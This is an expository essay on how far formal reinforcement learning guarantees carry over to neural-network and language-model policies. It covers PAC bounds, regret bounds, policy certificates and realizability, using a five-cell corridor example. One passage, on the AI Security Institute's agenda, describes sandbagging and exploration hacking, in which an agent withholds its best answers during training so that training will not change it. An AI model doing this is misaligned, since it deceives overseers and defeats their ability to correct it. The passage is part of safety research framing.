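# Whether formal reinforcement learning guarantees carry over to large learned policies

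## What a guarantee in reinforcement learning promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to build game players and robot controllers, and to train language models that have already learned to predict text.

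Researchers have proved that certain reinforcement learning algorithms find good policies (rules for acting) within a known number of trials, or that a particular policy stays within stated limits. The theory is most precise for problems small enough to write out as a table, while deep neural networks remain hard to analyse, as *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) points out. Most policies that people now care about are large neural networks, so it matters how much of the theory applies to them.

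### A robot in a corridor

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a reward and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

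Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells. A good charger in cell 5 gives a reward of 1, a weak one in cell 1 gives 0.1, and reaching either ends the episode. In cells 2, 3 and 4 the robot can move left or right. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go right" and "toss a coin" are both policies.

The return is the sum of the robot's rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks right from cell 2 gets its reward of 1 on the third move, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode. When episodes have no fixed end, 1/(1−γ) serves as the horizon, giving 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. It is also an upper bound on the return if no single reward exceeds 1.

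The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The Q-function gives the expected return from a state and a first action, after which the agent follows the policy. The Q-function for the best policy in the corridor is a table with six entries.

| State | Q of moving left | Q of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Cell 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Cell 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

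Each entry follows from its neighbours. Moving left from cell 3 pays nothing at once and leads to cell 2, where the best action is worth 0.81, so the entry is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. This is the Bellman equation for the best policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value, over next states s′, of the largest Q(s′, a′)

An agent that knows the MDP can solve the equation by starting with a table of zeros and applying the right-hand side to the whole table in repeated sweeps. In the corridor, every entry is exact after four sweeps. In general, as Chi and colleagues explain, each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ, so the table always converges to the right answer.

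In reinforcement learning, though, the agent does not know the MDP and has to learn what its actions do by taking them. Suppose the robot starts in cell 2, happens to step left, and collects 0.1. If it repeats whatever has earned a reward so far, it will collect 0.1 forever and never learn about the good charger. It has to explore, which means giving up some reward now for information. Much of the theory is about how to explore without wasting too many trials.

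### Neural networks and language models as policies

If the state is a camera picture of 100 by 100 black-or-white pixels instead of a cell number, there are 2^10,000 possible states, too many for any table to hold. A neural network can compute Q-values, or the probabilities of the actions, from the picture using a fixed set of adjustable numbers called parameters. This is called function approximation, whereas a tabular method keeps a separate entry for each state and action.

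*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how deep reinforcement learning still uses the Bellman equation but replaces the exact table with a network and exact averages with samples. An agent can correct one entry in a table without changing the others, but each correction in a network changes parameters that the other values share. The proof that every sweep shrinks the error therefore no longer applies as it stands. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "assuming tabular convergence transfers to neural networks" as a pitfall.

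A language model fits the same scheme. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, treat the prompt and the text written so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The transition only appends the new token to the text. The reward is zero until the response is complete, when a grader scores the whole response. The model is the policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token.

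*CPGD* (2025) presents both the token-level version and a response-level one, in which the state is the prompt, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this the bandit view, "bandit" being the field's word for a problem with no later states to plan for. The choice of view changes the quantities that go into a theorem. A model that writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 makes 1,000 decisions with 100,000 options each on the token view, but one decision with 10 to the power of 5,000 options on the response view. The response view shortens the horizon but greatly enlarges the set of actions, so a bound that grows with either will be weak in at least one of the two views.

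### The parts of a guarantee

The best-known guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the usual definition: with probability at least 1−δ, after at most a stated number of episodes, the algorithm outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. For the corridor, the guarantee might be that with probability at least 95%, after 500 episodes, the policy earns at least 0.76 from cell 2, where the best possible is 0.81.

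That promise is about an algorithm, and it normally covers every MDP of a given size, so the algorithm has to succeed wherever the chargers stand. Other guarantees cover one policy in a narrower range of situations. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the average reward of a trained language model on prompts drawn from the same source as its training prompts. The result does not cover live online tools or environments that change between training and use.

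A guarantee may contain two probabilities, which are easy to confuse because both can appear as "with high probability". *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that must stay in a safe region for a whole episode with, say, 99% probability. That figure describes the robot's behaviour. The paper's theorem about training holds with a separate probability, which accounts for chance in the samples and falls with every policy update. If the failure chance is 0.001 per update, the theorem guarantees nothing after 1,000 updates. Correcting for this takes few extra trial runs, since the number needed per update grows only with the logarithm of the confidence demanded.

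Guarantees also differ in the standard they measure a policy against. The PAC definition uses the best possible policy. Other guarantees may use a fixed safety limit or the best policy that the chosen network can express, which may be poor. For performance, Mestres and colleagues prove only that training comes close to a point where no small permitted change to the parameters would bring a first-order improvement. Such a point can be far from the best policy.

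A guarantee in reinforcement learning applies to a particular reward, which may not be the one people report or care about. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives the example of Atari video games, a long-standing benchmark for algorithms. Agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so gaining 1 point and gaining 1,000 both count as 1. They also maximise a discounted return, while the published scores are undiscounted. A proof that an agent's policy is best for its training reward therefore would not show that it is best for the score.

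### Learning processes and finished policies

PAC guarantees and regret bounds are both promises about a learning process, made before it begins. A regret bound limits the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with one that followed the best policy from the start. PAC bounds suit cases where only the final policy matters, while regret bounds suit an agent that learns while in use, provided its occasional mistakes are tolerable.

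Other guarantees concern a finished policy. A certificate is a checkable bound or proof about one particular policy, for instance that a controller never leaves a safe region. A test-based bound uses a policy's results on a sample of cases to limit how much worse it can do on new cases of the same kind. The bound of Zhu and colleagues is of this kind. It depends on the final model's measured reward and on how far the changes made by training can be compressed, and it holds whatever procedure produced the model. This is a large advantage for neural networks, whose training is the hardest part to analyse. But such a bound cannot show in advance whether training will work.

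Both families matter for AI safety. The research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes an area called *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, which aims to stress-test agents and "prove when they can't game, sandbag or exploit rewards", where sandbagging means underperforming on purpose. Most of the problems it lists call for experiments, but a proof would be useful for one of them, exploration hacking, in which an agent withholds its best answers during training so that training will not change it. AISI notes that this could do harm even if every policy with the highest reward is safe. To argue that a trained policy is safe because the best policy is safe, one also needs a guarantee that training finds the best policy, and exploration hacking can prevent training from doing so.

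AISI's *Learning Theory*, a companion page, notes that regret bounds concern averages, so single errors can still occur, and in some uses a single error could do large-scale harm. The institute also wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for today's largest models, since much existing alignment theory concerns idealised learners that nobody could build.

### Three ways a guarantee can fail to carry over

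A correct theorem can still be useless for a given neural network. One of its assumptions may be false for that network, its bound may be vacuous, or the algorithm someone ran may differ from the one in the theorem.

Guarantees often rest on assumptions that are false in practice. Many analyses of deep Q-learning, which trains a network to approximate the Q-function, treat the training data as independent samples. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* points out that an agent gathers its data sequentially, so each sample depends on earlier ones. The assumption that the agent faces an MDP can also be false. Atari agents normally see only a short stack of recent frames, which Castro argues are partial observations of the game and not its state. Theorems about function approximation often assume realizability, meaning that the chosen class of functions contains the true optimal value function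 (or the true policy or model). According to Steier, applying bounds for linear models to the features of an arbitrary deep network breaks this assumption and can produce misleading confidence. The effect of a small violation varies, but *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites cases in which even mild misspecification makes the guarantee collapse. A conclusion can still be true when an assumption is false, but confidence in it then has to come from something other than the theorem. Deep Q-learning, for example, reached superhuman scores on Atari games without meeting the conditions.

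A bound is vacuous if it is true but rules nothing out. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which studies agents with a recovery mechanism that steps in when they get into trouble, bounds a gap in performance by a quantity β times 2r/(1−γ)², where r is the largest reward. With r = 10 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 200,000. But if rewards lie between −10 and 10, no two returns can differ by more than 2,000, so the bound rules nothing out unless β is below 0.01. The paper therefore uses the inequality only to argue that reducing β should narrow the gap. That is a legitimate use of a loose bound, but not the kind of guarantee a safety engineer would want. Long horizons often make bounds vacuous. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) reports that early bounds of the kind that Zhu and colleagues build on were numerically vacuous for the effective horizons typical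 of modern tasks. For language models with billions of parameters, however, Zhu and colleagues obtain lower bounds on accuracy within 6–11% of the accuracy they measured, though this requires compressing what training changed to a tiny size.

The third failure is that the algorithm being run differs from the one in the theorem, which is easy to miss because the two often share a name. Training a language model usually involves one program that generates responses and another that updates the parameters. Han and Hu explain that the two programs can compute different token probabilities even from identical parameters, so the policy that generates the data differs slightly from the policy being trained. Reweighting each response can correct for this, but over a long response the weights can span several orders of magnitude. Practitioners therefore clip or truncate the weights, and the resulting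 update no longer follows the exact gradient in the textbook theorem. Details that no theorem mentions can matter as much. Castro recalls that a well-known Atari agent improved significantly when researchers changed only the optimiser that adjusts its parameters.

Mestres and colleagues prove that violations of a safety constraint stay small throughout training if the first policy is safe, up to an error that depends on the number of trial runs and the bias of the estimates. They report that their experiments training a humanoid robot used fewer trial runs than the theorem requires and did not meet its condition on step size. The guarantee was also loose compared with the safety they observed. Their estimates came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular training algorithm whose shortcuts introduce bias, and they have no tight figure for that bias. The robot still learned to squat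 and crawl within its height limits. Plain PPO broke those limits, but PPO with a well-chosen penalty for unsafe states did about as well as their method on squatting. Because the experiments did not meet all the theorem's conditions, the evidence for the robot's safety comes from the trials.

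## PAC, regret and policy-certificate bounds for small state spaces

The strongest guarantees cover tasks small enough for an agent to keep a table of S states and A actions. Theorists have known since the late 1990s how to learn such tasks in a bounded number of steps, and for several kinds of guarantee they now know approximately how many steps are needed.

### Counting mistakes

The PAC guarantee for the corridor robot concerned the policy that an algorithm outputs at the end of training. An agent that keeps learning while in use has no such end point, so Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, count the steps on which it acts badly. Step t counts as a mistake if

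V^A(s_t) < V\*(s_t) − ε

Here V^A(s_t) is the expected return from the current state if the algorithm keeps running and learning, and V\*(s_t) is the expected return of the best policy from the same state. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every ε and δ, with probability at least 1−δ, the number of mistakes over an unlimited run stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ).

As Strehl and colleagues point out, the definition does not limit when the mistakes happen or how bad they are. An agent allowed 1,000 mistakes could make the last one after ten years of good behaviour, and that mistake could be disastrous. The definition also compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, so an agent that has reached a dead end makes no further mistakes if it does the best it can there.

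### E3 and R-MAX

Early theorems about reinforcement learning were mostly asymptotic. Q-learning, for example, converges to the right values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, but this result doesn't bound the number of steps needed. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gave the first polynomial bound for general MDPs, with an algorithm called E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"). In an unfamiliar state, the E3 agent takes the action it has tried least. After enough visits the state becomes "known", because the agent's estimates of what happens there are accurate. From a known state the agent computes two plans, one to earn as much as possible within the known states and one to leave them as fast as possible. Kearns and Singh proved that at least one plan must work well. If the best policy earns its reward within the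 known states, the first plan can earn nearly as much, and if not, the second can quickly reach a state that isn't yet known.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaced the two plans with one. The R-MAX agent keeps a deliberately overoptimistic model of the whole MDP and proceeds as follows.

1. At the start, every action in every state of the model pays the largest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state that pays Rmax forever.
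2. The agent computes the best plan for the next T steps in this model and follows it.
3. After each action, it records the reward and the next state.
4. Once it has K records for an action in a state, it marks that pair as known, replaces the imaginary transition with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

The corridor robot that stepped left from cell 2 and collected 0.1 would no longer be stuck. Once its estimate for left is 0.1, its estimate for right is still far higher, so it goes right. Repeating this comparison eventually takes it to the good charger.

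The proof uses the fact that the optimistic model never undervalues a policy, so the reward it predicts for its best plan is at least what the best real policy earns. The model and reality differ only on paths that reach an unknown pair. A plan that earns more than α below the best average reward must therefore reach an unknown pair within T steps with probability at least α/Rmax. Every such visit adds a record, and the agent needs at most S × A × K records, so exploration has to end.

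K in the proof is roughly (4 × S × T × Rmax/ε)³. For the five-cell corridor, with T = 10, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.05, that comes to about 64 billion visits for each action in each cell. If the robot's moves always succeed, one visit is enough, but the agent starts without that information, and the theorem has to hold for every MDP of that size.

Strehl and colleagues later bounded the mistakes of R-MAX in discounted tasks by about S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound contains S² because the model has a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. They also proved that in the worst case any algorithm makes at least on the order of SA/ε² mistakes, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

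### Regret, UCRL2 and UCBVI

Regret measures lost reward instead of counting bad steps. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) define it for undiscounted tasks as T × ρ\* minus the reward collected in T steps, where ρ\* is the best achievable average reward per step. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

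Their algorithm, UCRL2, uses the same principle as R-MAX, optimism in the face of uncertainty, but reduces the optimism gradually. The agent puts a margin of error around the estimated reward and transition probabilities of each state-action pair, and the margin narrows with more visits. Among the MDPs that fit within these margins, the agent picks the one with the highest achievable average reward. It follows the best policy for that MDP until it has doubled its visits to some state-action pair, then recalculates. The agent does well if the chosen MDP is about right, and otherwise collects data that rule it out.

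With probability at least 1−δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most 34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ)). The diameter D is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. If some state is impossible to return to, D is infinite and the bound no longer limits the regret. If the corridor's episodes never ended, D would be 4. With δ = 0.05, the bound would then be vacuous for about the first 18 million steps, because it would exceed T, the largest possible regret.

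Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which its expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT). That left a gap of about √(DS) between the upper and lower bounds. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019) closed it, up to logarithmic factors, in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*.

For tasks with episodes of H steps, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced UCBVI, which needs no search over possible MDPs. Before each episode the agent works backwards from the last step and computes, for every state and action,

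estimated Q = reward + average estimated value of the next states seen so far + bonus

The algorithm adds a bonus to each value estimate, caps the result at H, the number of steps in an episode, and takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. In the simplest version the bonus is 7HL/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and L is a logarithmic term. This bonus is large enough that, with high probability, no estimate falls below the true optimal value. The regret in an episode is then at most the amount by which the agent overestimated its own policy, which is roughly the sum of the bonuses for the state-action pairs it visited. Over n visits to the same pair, the terms 1/√1, 1/√2, … , 1/√n add up to about 2√n, so regret grows with the square root of time.

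A finer bonus, based on how much the estimated values of the next states vary, brings the regret down to about √(HSAT) after T steps. That matches the lower bound up to logarithms, but only once T reaches H³S³A. With 10,000 states, 10 actions and episodes of 100 steps, this is 10^19 steps. The textbook *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) covers similar results for tasks whose transition probabilities change from step to step. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) proves a regret of about √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5 for discounted tasks, with a nearly matching lower bound.

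In *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) reproduced a lower bound similar to that of Jaksch and colleagues. They also found that the published proof of another lower bound did not hold, and suggested treating that result as a conjecture.

### Why neither guarantee implies the other

An algorithm with a PAC guarantee can keep losing reward indefinitely. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, note that many PAC algorithms stop learning once they have a policy within ε of the best. If that policy is ε/2 worse than the best, the agent makes no more mistakes in the PAC sense, but it loses ε/2 in every later episode, so its regret grows linearly with time.

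One can still derive a regret bound from a PAC bound when the number of episodes is fixed. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and at most 1/ε² episodes fall short of the optimal return by more than ε. Over T episodes, the regret is at most 1/ε² for those episodes plus εT for the rest. For a million episodes, ε = 0.01 is close to the best choice and gives a bound of 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000. A good regret bound would be on the order of √T, or 1,000.

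An algorithm can have low regret and still make infinitely many mistakes, if they become rare enough. UCRL2 and UCBVI behave this way. Their confidence margins include the logarithm of the total time, so the margin around a neglected action slowly widens until the agent tries it again, even if its past results were poor. Regret also adds all losses together, so in a medical setting, a few patients with severe complications and many with mild side effects could produce the same total.

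Dann and colleagues proved that some versions of the PAC and regret guarantees are incompatible. Suppose there are two slot machines, A paying 0.6 on average and B paying 0.5. A PAC algorithm with a small enough ε must, with high probability, stop playing B after finitely many plays. If B instead pays 0.7 on average, there is still a small chance that its early payouts look as they would at 0.5. The algorithm then stops playing B and loses an average of 0.1 on every later play. Averaged over all runs, the loss therefore grows in proportion to time. So no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and an *expected* regret that grows more slowly than time on every such problem.

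Steier writes that sufficiently tight regret analyses can be converted back into PAC guarantees. This conflicts with a theorem of Dann and colleagues for guarantees that bound the number of mistakes, but it is reasonable for guarantees about a single policy that the algorithm outputs. If the average shortfall over all episodes is at most ε, a policy picked at random from those the agent used has an expected shortfall of at most ε.

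### Uniform-PAC

Dann and colleagues propose not fixing ε in advance. An algorithm is Uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1−δ, the limit on the number of episodes that fall short of optimal by more than ε holds for every ε at once. Even a slightly suboptimal policy counts as a mistake when ε is small enough, so with high probability the algorithm stops using such policies and converges to the best one.

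A Uniform-PAC bound includes an ordinary PAC bound for every ε, and combining these gives a regret bound. Suppose again that at most 1/ε² episodes fall short by more than ε, but now for every ε, and that there are T episodes. The first 1/√T of each episode's shortfall adds at most T × 1/√T = √T to the total regret. Any shortfall beyond that adds at most another √T in total, because so few episodes have large shortfalls. For a million episodes, regret is at most 2,000, compared with 20,000 from the PAC bound with a fixed ε. The incompatibility theorem does not rule this out, because the new regret bound holds with probability 1−δ rather than on average over all runs. In runs where the bound fails, regret may still grow in proportion to time.

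Dann and colleagues built an algorithm called UBEV to show that the definition can be met. It resembles UCBVI, but its margin for an action depends only on how often the agent has tried that action, so the margin does not widen while the agent tries other actions. For small ε, at most about SAH⁴/ε² episodes fall short by more than ε.

### Policy certificates

A Uniform-PAC bound limits the number of bad episodes but does not identify them, and a hospital would want to know whether the next patient's episode will be bad. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) has the algorithm issue a certificate before each episode, which gives a range that contains the expected return of its current policy and an upper limit on how far that policy falls short of the best. If the limit is too high, a person can step in. With probability at least 1−δ, every certificate throughout the run is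 correct. An algorithm could meet that condition by always reporting the largest possible shortfall, so the definition also requires the certificates to shrink at a stated rate.

Computing the certificate adds little to what an optimistic algorithm already does. ORLC, an algorithm for tabular tasks, works backwards through the episode as UCBVI does, but keeps two estimates for each state and action. It adds the margin of error to get an upper limit on the best achievable value, and subtracts it to get a lower limit on the value of the agent's own policy. The certificate is the difference between the two at the start state. Suppose that in cell 2 of the corridor the upper estimate is 0.85 and the lower one is 0.70. No policy earns more than 0.85 on average and the current one earns at least 0.70, so it falls short by at most 0.15. The true shortfall may be zero, but the agent has too little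 data to show it.

The number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most about SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε. For small ε, the first term dominates and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For larger ε, the second term can be much larger. With 10,000 states, 10 actions, H = 100 and ε = 1, the terms are 10^9 and 10^15 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A second algorithm handles tasks that vary with a context, such as a patient's background, provided rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on the context. In a simulation with 10 states and 40 actions, Dann and colleagues changed the mix of contexts after two million episodes. The agent's true shortfall and the certificates both jumped, and their correlation over the run was 0.94. This result is encouraging for detecting distribution shift, but the shift was mild because it changed which contexts arrived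 and not the linear rule the algorithm relied on. The certificates also concern the expected return, so a single episode can still be much worse than the certified range.

### The cost with a perfect simulator

In all of these settings, the agent has to reach a state before it can learn about it. A generative model removes this requirement. It is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, as often as requested. Sample complexity is then the number of simulator calls needed to find a policy within ε of the best. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) determines this number up to constant factors for methods that fix in advance how often to sample each state-action pair.

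The method they analyse is as simple as possible: sample every state-action pair n times, treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solve the resulting MDP. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total number of samples that suffices is

SA × 37² × log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

*Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013) gave an upper bound of the same form, but for policies it held only when ε was very small. Zurek and Chen report gaps in that paper's proof of the lower bound. Part of the difficulty is that the solved values and the estimated probabilities come from the same samples, while the standard inequalities apply only when the two are independent. Previous proofs avoided this problem by using a grid of fixed candidate values, but the size of the grid added logarithmic factors. Zurek and Chen found a measure of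 the error that increases with the candidate value, so controlling it at two end points is enough.

Suppose there are 10,000 states and 10 actions, with γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The largest possible return is 100, so the policy may fall short of optimal by at most 1% of that maximum. The logarithmic term is log(32,000,000), about 17.3, and 1/(1−γ)³ is a million. Each state-action pair then needs 1,369 × 17.3 × 1,000,000 samples, or about 2.4 × 10^10, and all 100,000 pairs need about 2.4 × 10^15. A simulator producing a million samples per second would take about 75 years to generate them.

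The true requirement may be far lower. Zurek and Chen's lower bound has the same form with much smaller constants, and for this example it requires at least about 18 million samples, or 180 per pair. The two bounds match up to constant factors, but here they differ by a factor of more than 100 million. A task with 10,000 states may therefore be quite manageable, and the theory does not rule out a method that solves it in minutes. Under both bounds, ten times as many states require slightly more than ten times as many samples.

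### When states are images or texts

The same growth appears in each of the guarantees above. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | What the bound limits | Upper bound | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | Steps more than ε from optimal | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | SA/ε² |
| UCRL2 | Regret after T steps | DS√(AT) | √(DSAT) |
| UCBVI | Regret after T steps, for large T | √(HSAT) | √(HSAT) |
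| ORLC | Episodes with a certificate above ε | SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε | SAH²/ε² |
| Solving a sampled model | Simulator calls | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²), if fixed in advance |

For the camera picture of 100 by 100 pixels, S is 2^10,000, or about 10^3010. With the other numbers unchanged, Zurek and Chen's lower bound rises from 18 million samples to about 10^3016. Even this lower bound is more samples than anyone could collect, so the huge constants in the upper bound no longer matter.

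A tabular agent would also fail in practice because a camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice. Nearly every state the agent meets is new, so its visit counts stay at zero or one. R-MAX would never mark a state-action pair as known, and would keep planning in a model made up entirely of its optimistic initial assumptions. The value estimates in UCBVI would stay at their cap of H, so every action would look equally good. An ORLC certificate would stay at the largest possible shortfall, which is a correct bound but gives no information about how good the policy is.

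A better tabular algorithm can't help either, because a lower bound applies to all of them. Zurek and Chen's proof uses a family of (S−1)(A−1) MDPs, nearly one for each state-action pair, and any method that succeeds on the whole family needs a number of samples that grows with SA. Their bound assumes that the number of samples per pair is fixed in advance, but the earlier lower bounds they list for adaptive methods, which choose each sample based on earlier ones, are also proportional to SA. Adapting could save at most a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

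These lower bounds are for unknown transitions, so the argument changes slightly for language models, where only the score of the finished response is unknown. If exactly one of the 10^5,000 possible 1,000-token responses scores 1 and the rest score 0, a learner with no other information has to try half of them on average before it finds the right one.

These are worst-case bounds, so they allow the value of one image to be unrelated to that of another that differs by a single pixel. In real tasks, the values of similar images are usually related, which is why networks can learn them at all. Strehl and colleagues noted that known structure, such as a state made up of separate variables with few links between them, can reduce the number of samples exponentially. Kearns and Singh left state spaces too large for a table to future work on function approximation. A useful guarantee for images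 or text has to assume something about how the values of different states are related, which excludes most of the MDPs that a tabular theorem covers.

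## Whether the network can represent the right values

Theorists link the values of different states by giving the learner a function class, which is a set of candidate answers. One example is the set of all functions a network can compute with some setting of its parameters. Theorists usually also assume realizability, which means the class contains the right answer.

*An Incomplete Theory for RL*, an essay by the theorist Gene Li, describes three versions of realizability. Model realizability, the strongest, means that a class of candidate MDPs contains the true one. Value realizability means that a class of Q-functions contains Q\*, the Q-function of the best policy. Policy realizability, the weakest, means only that a class of policies contains the best one. Each version implies the next, because one can compute Q\* from the MDP and the best policy from Q\*. The reverse does not hold.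 In the corridor, "always go right" is the best policy whether the good charger gives a reward of 1 or 100, so knowing the policy does not determine the values.

### Learning without realizability

Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, has guarantees that need no such assumption. In what theorists call the agnostic setting, a learner with enough examples finds a rule nearly as good as the best one in its class, even if the best one is poor. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so finding a rule within ε = 0.1 of the best among 2^50 takes about 3,500 examples, ignoring constants. The number is this small because the learner can test every rule on each labelled example.

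Reinforcement learning can lose this advantage, as an example in Li's essay shows. Suppose an agent goes left or right 50 times, ending at one of the 2^50 leaves of a tree. Only one leaf gives a reward. The class has one policy for each sequence of choices, so it contains the best one. But each episode tests only one policy, so finding the reward takes about 560 trillion episodes on average. Model realizability would not help either, because one could write down 2^50 candidate MDPs that include the true one. Guarantees therefore need a second kind of assumption, which limits how many different situations the policies can lead to.

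For an arbitrary policy class, the relevant number is the spanning capacity C, the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in the class can reach at any one step of a deterministic MDP. In the tree, C is 2^50. If each policy departs from a default action in only one state, C is H + 1. *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning*, a note on a problem from Li's thesis, collects the known results. With a simulator, learning requires at least about C/ε² samples, and about HC/ε² times the logarithm of the number of policies is enough. Without a simulator, no bound polynomial in C can hold for every class, and it was still open in March 2026 whether a slightly weaker bound holds. A large network can choose almost any action in each of many states, so its spanning capacity is probably close to the maximum of A^H, which would make agnostic guarantees of little use.

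### Linear values can still take exponentially many samples

Another approach is to assume that Q\* has a simple form. Suppose each state-action pair has d known numerical features φ(s, a), and Q\*(s, a) is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. In supervised learning, linear regression finds d weights from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Whether reinforcement learning could do something similar was a major open problem.

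Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that learning can be intractable even when the optimal action values are a linear function of known features. Even with a simulator, any algorithm that works on all such tasks needs a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d, the number of features, and H, the number of steps in an episode. Their construction relies on d-dimensional space having room for exponentially many vectors that are almost at right angles to each other. Each action has one of these vectors as its features, and the hidden weights equal the vector of the best action. The other actions all look about the same, so trying a wrong one reveals almost nothing about which is right. Rewards arrive only at the last step, where the differences between actions are exponentially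 small and random noise hides them.

The noise is essential. Weisz and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that acts suboptimally in at most d episodes when transitions and rewards are both deterministic.

Learning can be hard even when the differences between actions are not small. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that it can take exponentially many samples even if the best action beats every other action by a fixed margin in every state. In the paper's MDP, one secret action is best everywhere, by at least 1/24. Any other action ends the episode with a probability of at least one half, and otherwise leads to a state labelled with that action's number. The agent learns about the secret action only by taking it or by surviving to the last step. With about 10,000 features, the construction allows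 10^15 actions, so the agent is extremely unlikely to guess the secret one. In an episode of 50 steps, the chance of surviving to the last step without it is below one in 500 trillion.

With a fixed margin, a simulator reduces the number of samples the linear problem needs from exponential to polynomial. It can place the agent directly at the last step, where the rewards depend linearly on the secret weights. Regression then recovers the weights, and the margin makes it possible to identify the best action. Wang and colleagues point out that in tabular tasks, a simulator makes almost no difference to the known bounds.

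Both constructions use an enormous number of actions. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) reduced the number to roughly the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H, which is ten actions for d = 10,000 and H = 100. Their lower bound is also weaker. With these values it is 2^(10c) for some constant c, or about 1,000 queries to the simulator if c = 1. For a fixed number of actions A and linear optimal state values, they also proved an upper bound polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where δ is the permitted shortfall. With the same values and δ = 1, (dH/δ)^A is 10^60. The theory therefore leaves open whether a task of this size is easy or impossible.

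### Bellman completeness

Standard methods can fail even when the class contains Q\*, because they don't have access to Q\* while learning. Fitted value iteration works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits a function from the class to targets made up of the reward plus the largest estimated Q-value at the next step. Errors in those estimates make the targets differ from Q\*, so they may not match any function in the class, and the method then uses the closest one. *RL with Linear Features* (Brantley and Kakade) shows that for linear classes with d features, this can multiply the previous error by √d at every step. With 100 features and 10 steps, the error can grow by a factor of 10^10.

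In an example from their lecture, every policy has a linear Q-function and a fixed dataset covers all d feature directions equally. Estimating the value of a single policy still takes on the order of (d/2)^H samples, or 10^10 for d = 20 and H = 10. At each step, one state is missing from the data, so the method infers its value by multiplying the average value of the others by √(d/2). Small errors therefore grow as the method works backwards. An agent that could act in this environment could avoid this problem by trying all 220 state-action pairs.

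Bellman completeness requires that for every function in the class, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation computed from it is also in the class. Some function in the class then always matches the targets, so errors from later steps carry over without growing.

The corridor illustrates an odd property of the assumption. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot can only move right, so a value function needs only two numbers, the values of cells 3 and 4. One Bellman step sets the value of cell 4 to 1, because the charger is next, and the value of cell 3 to 0.9 times the old value of cell 4.

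| Function | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | After one Bellman step |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (the true values) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 and 1, which is f |
| g | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 and 1, which is h |
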